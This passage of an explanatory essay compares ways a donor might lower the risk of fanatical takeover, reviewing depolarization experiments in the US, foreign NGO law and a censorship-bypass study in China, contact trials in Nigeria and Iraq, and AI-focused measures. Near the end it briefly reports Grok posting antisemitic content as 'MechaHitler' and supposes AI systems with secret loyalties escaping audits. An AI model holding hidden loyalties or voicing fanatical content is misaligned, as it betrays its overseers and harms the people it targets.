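In the earlier examples, t (the proportion by which a million dollars reduces the chance of a fanatical takeover) was five times as high in the third country as in the United States, and lowest in China. All three values were guesses. Experiments since the mid-2010s in the United States, China and places with recent religious violence help a little with such guesses. They measured dislike of opponents, trust in a government, or willingness to share money with a stranger of another faith, rather than the chance of a takeover.

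### Twenty-five treatments tested on 32,000 Americans

In the largest American experiment, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) publicly invited proposals for short online treatments that might make people less hostile to the other party or less willing to damage democracy. They received 252 proposals and chose 25 with help from an expert panel. They then randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of the treatments or to a control group, and scored everyone's attitudes from 0 to 100.

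| Attitude | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points | 53% |

A video of British people bonding despite their political disagreements reduced dislike the most. The average treatment reduced it by 5.0 points, about as much as dislike had grown in eight years. Treatment also changed how participants divided 50 cents with a stranger from the other party. Those in the control group gave 17.6 cents, and treatment raised this by 2.2 cents on average.

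Other treatments worked better against undemocratic attitudes. Many Americans overestimate how many of their opponents would break democratic rules, and showing them the real survey figures cut their own support for breaking those rules by 5.8 points. An advertisement in which both candidates for governor of Utah promised to respect the election result cut support for violence by 2.0 points.

Some treatments did harm. A video about collapsing democracies, which ended with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. Telling people that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict was the second most effective treatment for reducing dislike, but it increased support for undemocratic practices.

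### Whether partisan dislike is a fair proxy for fanaticism

Disliking the other party is at most a mild form of one component of fanaticism, the division into "us" and "them". It also seems to be a poor proxy for fanaticism, because how much a treatment reduced dislike was practically unrelated to how much it reduced support for violence. Voelkel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between the two effects across all 25 treatments, while academics who study polarization had predicted 0.46. For support for undemocratic practices, the correlation was 0.25.

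Dislike was more closely related to voting. Treatments that reduced it also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for candidates of their own party who had broken democratic rules (a correlation of 0.56). This matters if a fanatic tries to take power through elections, because the main obstacle may be supporters willing to desert him.

So partisan dislike is a poor proxy for fanaticism, though it may affect whether voters stop a fanatic. The experiment also didn't measure dogmatic certainty. Its participants were ordinary party supporters from online panels, and a committed fanatic might react differently to a friendly video.

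### How quickly the effects fade

Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 earlier studies in *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025). The average treatment reduced dislike by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Three quarters of the effect disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). The three researchers also ran two experiments. In one, with 3,500 people, some participants received several treatments at once. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received a repeat treatment later. Neither approach made the effect much larger or longer-lasting.

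An effect of 5.4 points that shrinks by 75% in a week averages about 2.9 points over that week. Suppose, generously, that a weekly video could restore the full effect every time and that a donor could show it to 150 million voters for 10 cents a view. Keeping dislike 2.9 points lower would then cost $780 million a year, and the benefit would almost vanish within two weeks of the last video.

Hall and colleagues got a somewhat better result by showing people three videos, one a week. Malka and Druckman (2026) note in *The aspiration for scalable citizen-level interventions and the missing tests of countermessaging* that dislike was still lower two to four weeks later, though by less than at first. But they warn that a large campaign would provoke a response from politicians who benefit from hostility. In an earlier experiment, a single opposing message wiped out the benefit of correcting people's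 beliefs about their opponents, which had been one of the best treatments for reducing support for violence.

Campaigners against polarization are probably also outspent. Rachel Hartman and colleagues, in *Interventions to Reduce Animosity*, describe millions of dollars invested across hundreds of organisations. *Destabilization of the United States* guesses that for every dollar spent on reducing polarization, people spend at least a hundred on making it worse. If that is right, it could mean either that the field needs more money or that a donor's extra million would make no noticeable difference.

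### The case for electoral reform

Holliday and his co-authors conclude that lasting change probably requires changing politicians' behaviour and incentives. Electoral reform is the most developed proposal of this kind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues) draws on the political scientist Lee Drutman, who blames much of American polarization on electing one representative per district, with the seat going to whoever gets the most votes. This system favours two large parties, and each can win by making voters afraid of the other. Under proportional representation, parties win seats in proportion to their votes, so one party rarely has a majority. A party that calls all the others evil will struggle to find coalition partners.

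The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because few countries change their electoral system and none does so at random. Trends in partisan dislike in twelve rich democracies allow a rough comparison. Dislike rose by an average of 0.6 points per decade in Australia, Britain, Canada and France, which elect their main chamber from single-member districts. It fell by an average of 0.2 points per decade in Denmark, Germany, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which have long used proportional representation. But countries within each group varied so much that the 0.8-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Dislike rose almost as fast in Switzerland as in the United States, and it fell in Britain.

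Weimar Germany also had proportional representation, which gave the Nazis 12 seats in parliament in 1928 with less than 3% of the vote. But a plurality system might have given them a majority of seats in July 1932, when they had 37% of the vote and were by far the largest party.

Congress could introduce proportional representation for the House of Representatives by ordinary law, but the presidency would still have a single winner. Reform may also come too late if advanced AI arrives soon. In New Zealand, a royal commission recommended proportional representation in 1986, and voters approved it in 1993 and first used it in 1996. American campaigners raised more than $100 million for changes to state voting rules in 2024, but voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon rejected ranked-choice voting that November.

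### What Chinese law permits

In China, foreign organisations cannot legally do most of the work that Americans do against polarization. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016), in force since January 2017, allows foreign foundations, think tanks and other non-profit groups to work on the economy, education, science, culture, health, sport, the environment, and poverty and disaster relief. It bars them from carrying out or funding political activities.

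A foreign group can work legally in China in two ways. It can open an office, but it must first find a Chinese government department or state-approved body to sponsor it and then register with the police. Or it can run a temporary project of up to a year with a Chinese partner, such as a public institution, which must notify the police at least 15 days before the project starts. Finding a sponsor is the main difficulty. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) reports that possible sponsors worry about being held liable for a foreign group's activities.

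Chinese police can inspect offices, question staff and examine bank accounts. They can detain people for up to 15 days for political work that isn't otherwise a crime. Chinese citizens who knowingly work with an unregistered foreign group risk up to ten days in detention. A foreign donor who ignores the law might only be barred from working in China, while a Chinese partner could be detained.

Within these limits, foreign groups are active in China. They had 728 registered offices there in March 2026, and 62 groups opened offices in 2025, the most in five years. Sinica Podcast's *Mark Sidel on China's Oversight* (2025) also reports more than 6,600 filings for temporary activities by January 2025. Little of this resembles work against fanaticism. ChinaFile found that trade and industry associations made up nearly 80% of the offices registered in 2021, and that about half of all temporary activities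 involved education.

### Uncensored internet for Beijing students

One experiment suggests that outside information can change political attitudes in China. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) randomly assigned 1,800 university students in Beijing to either a control group or a group that received free tools to bypass internet censorship for 18 months. For the first four months, they also encouraged some students to visit blocked Western news sites, using newsletters and then quizzes with small cash prizes.

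Giving students in China tools to bypass internet censorship changed little by itself. Nearly half of those who received the tools never used them, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used them to read foreign news, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Students who were encouraged with prizes started spending over five minutes a week on the *New York Times*' Chinese site. They kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to it later paid to keep their access.

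Access combined with encouragement also changed beliefs. Students who received both knew more about censored events, trusted the government about 21% less and were more pessimistic about the economy. Chen and Yang ranked all the students on a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and plans, and the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The change was moderate but still present after 18 months, far longer than the American effects lasted.

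Knowledge of censored events spread slowly among students. If a student learned of an event from foreign news, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small to inform most students unless many more of them are encouraged to read foreign news.

Students can lose trust in the government without becoming less fanatical. A student who stops believing official news might become more open-minded, or might decide that the Party has betrayed Mao. Students in the group were also 64% more likely to plan to study abroad. If those who changed most left the country, they would have little influence on who runs it.

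Repeating the experiment as a campaign would be dangerous. In December 2017 a Chinese court sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison for selling software that bypasses censorship. Any students who took part would face far more risk than the foreign donor.

### Talking about AI risk

Dialogue about dangerous AI is one of the few options in China that is both lawful and fairly safe. Separate rules cover academic exchanges and foreign non-profits, but both are banned from threatening national security. Officials also want some of this contact. Since January 2026, the authorities in Lin-gang, a special economic area in Shanghai, have been able to sponsor foreign technology groups themselves, which removes the usual difficulty of finding a sponsor.

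Such meetings already take place. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the fifth in a series of dialogues between leading Chinese and Western scientists, where participants urged governments to recognise the shared threat from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four meetings on AI and security that Chinese and European experts held in 2024 and 2025. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, has called for attention to "existential risks" from AI.

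Governments have been slower. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Private meetings on AI might help to prepare an agreement, as the Pugwash conferences of American and Soviet scientists did for nuclear arms control. Nobody has measured what these private meetings achieve, and they don't aim to make anyone less fanatical. But Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and the meetings may lead the people who advise on those releases to take misuse by fanatics more seriously.

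### A trial in northern Nigeria

Some of the best evidence from outside the countries that build frontier AI comes from Kaduna, a Nigerian city where fighting between Christians and Muslims has killed well over a thousand people since 2000. The political scientists Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren recruited 849 young men from riot-prone neighbourhoods and offered a randomly chosen group of them a 16-week computer course. They also randomly assigned the men on the course to either single-religion or mixed classes. The course contained no messages about peace, so participants had little reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

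Prejudice did not change, but in games with real money, men from mixed classes discriminated less against the other religion than men from single-religion classes did. Most of this difference arose because men from single-religion classes discriminated more than men who had taken no course. A donor who paid for job training in only one religious community could therefore make relations worse without mentioning religion.

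In a trial in Iraq, the political scientist Salma Mousa assigned Christian footballers displaced by ISIS to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Six months after the season, those with Muslim teammates were more likely to train with Muslims. But they were not much more willing to mix with Muslim strangers elsewhere, for example by visiting a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul.

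The closest guide to cost is a Liberian programme that gave therapy and cash to men at high risk of crime and violence. It cost about $530 per man, and participants still reported less crime and violence ten years later. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 1,900 men in a city the size of Kaduna, which has more than a million people. That could be good value if the programme prevents a riot. But the men were not fanatics, and none of these trials tested whether a programme makes fanatics less likely to take over a state.

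More such trials will probably follow. Cruz, Larreguy and Tiburcio (2025), in *Political Polarisation*, describe a growing body of research on promising remedies in poorer democracies. Brazil shows why such research needs control groups. Hostility between supporters of Lula and Bolsonaro eased after the 2022 election. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* suggests this may be because people thought less about which politician they supported. Without a control group, a charity that had started work during the campaign could easily have credited its own work for the change.

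### When outside help backfires

Foreigners have sometimes helped change illiberal countries for the better. Althaus and colleagues point to Eastern Europe, where most communist states became democracies around 1990 and deliberate outside efforts sped up the change. Similar methods today would include supporting opposition movements and independent media, attaching conditions to aid, and imposing sanctions. But Althaus and colleagues warn that such work is prone to backfire and that governments already do a lot of it.

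Iran is the usual example of how foreign interference can backfire. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow its elected prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and strengthened the Shah. Khomeini's movement later used resentment of that coup against both the Shah and the United States.

Distrust can also spread to people who had no part in the operation that caused it. In 2011 the CIA used a sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan while searching for Osama bin Laden. After this became known, militants banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled and murdered health workers, and the government expelled the foreign staff of Save the Children, which denied any involvement. A foundation that pays for interfaith classes in Pakistan today could face the same suspicion.

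Helping people to emigrate avoids some of these problems because the work takes place abroad. Althaus and colleagues suggest that democracies admit more skilled immigrants, which would strengthen the democracies and weaken authoritarian states. But the people who leave may be those most likely to resist a fanatical government at home.

| | United States | China | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
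| Best-measured effect | Dislike down about 5 points out of 100 | Median student up 8 percentiles in knowledge and critical attitudes | Less discrimination in mixed than in single-religion classes, but no change in prejudice |
| Duration | Mostly gone in two weeks | At least 18 months | Six months in Iraq, for contact with fellow players |
| Legal access | Open | Police registration or filing, and no political work | Varies by country |
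| Existing spending | Millions of dollars across hundreds of organisations | Mostly on trade and education | Mainly aid agencies and governments |
| Main backfire risk | Opposing campaigns, and more support for violence | Punishment of Chinese partners | Stronger group loyalties and distrust of foreigners |

These effects are not on the same scale, so the table can't be used to rank the countries by t. It does give a reason to doubt that money spent on changing American minds achieves more than money spent elsewhere. The higher, made-up value of t for the third country may be about right for reducing local violence, but there is no evidence that it is right for preventing a takeover.

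### Keeping AI away from fanatics

Althaus and colleagues plan to devote most of their effort to measures aimed at AI itself. Their preference for these over political and social work rests on argument, because nobody has run a trial. The most convincing part of the argument is that a handful of companies train nearly all frontier models, whereas a campaign to change American opinion has to reach many millions of people repeatedly.

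Some of these measures restrict access to advanced AI. Companies can protect their models better against theft. Althaus and colleagues cite a RAND analysis that found companies unprepared for the most capable state hackers. Governments can track advanced chips and keep important data centres out of authoritarian countries. However, export controls may increase tension with China and push it to develop its own chips faster.

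Others try to shape how AI systems behave. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", so even a leading company can release a model that sounds fanatical. Althaus and colleagues doubt that removing *Mein Kampf* and similar texts from training data works well, and a model needs to know about such ideas to argue against them. They prefer adding training examples that show humility and compassion, training models on written principles, and testing the models for fanatical traits before release.

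A well-behaved model might also change its users' minds. In a study that Althaus and colleagues cite, GPT-4 discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them and answered each person's own arguments. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. It lasted much longer than the effects of the American treatments for partisan dislike, perhaps because GPT-4 gave people facts they could remember rather than a pleasant feeling. But believing a conspiracy theory is very different from being a fanatic, and a company could use a model's ability to persuade to spread dogma.

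An AI measure could beat persuasion, as in this invented example. Suppose a fifth of the American risk comes from AI systems with secret loyalties, and better audits cut the share that escape detection from 40% to 30%. The total risk falls by 5%. If the audits cost $20 million, t is 0.0025, or 25 times the value assumed earlier for the United States. If there is a 90% chance that companies would have paid for the audits anyway, t falls to 0.00025, still 2.5 times the earlier value.

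The main weakness of these measures is that someone has to keep them in place. A fanatic who gained full control of a company or government could cancel the audits and retrain the model. Althaus and colleagues admit that their distinction between societal and AI-related work is somewhat artificial, because many AI measures depend on competent governments and reasonable people in power. This is a reason for American political work besides reducing hostility between voters, but the work would target the officials and legislators who deal with AI.

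### How this changes the choice of country

A donor who wants to persuade people has to work where they live, but measures aimed at AI can also protect against fanatics in other countries. For example, better security at an AI company in San Francisco makes theft harder for hackers in Iran and North Korea, as well as for an American extremist on the staff.

Suppose ten countries are like the third one, each with a 30% chance of getting dangerous AI later (q), a 20% chance of a fanatical takeover (r) and a tenth of the leading country's capacity for harm (d). A total of $20 million of security work lowers q from 30% to 29.7% in all ten. The reduction is small because most of these countries could download an open-weight model. The risk across all ten would still fall by 0.0006, or 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per million dollars. That is about nine times the reduction per million dollars from working inside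 the third country in the earlier example.

Most such work would take place in the United States. Some would suit countries such as the Netherlands, which has few fanatics and no frontier models but can refuse to export chipmaking machines. Work in China also becomes more practical, because a foreign group that could never promote democracy there can lawfully discuss AI safety with the scientists who advise on it.

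Measures aimed at AI do much less for people whom fanatics already threaten. Only work in their own countries could help them, and the Kaduna trial suggests that this work has to bring the two sides together in person.
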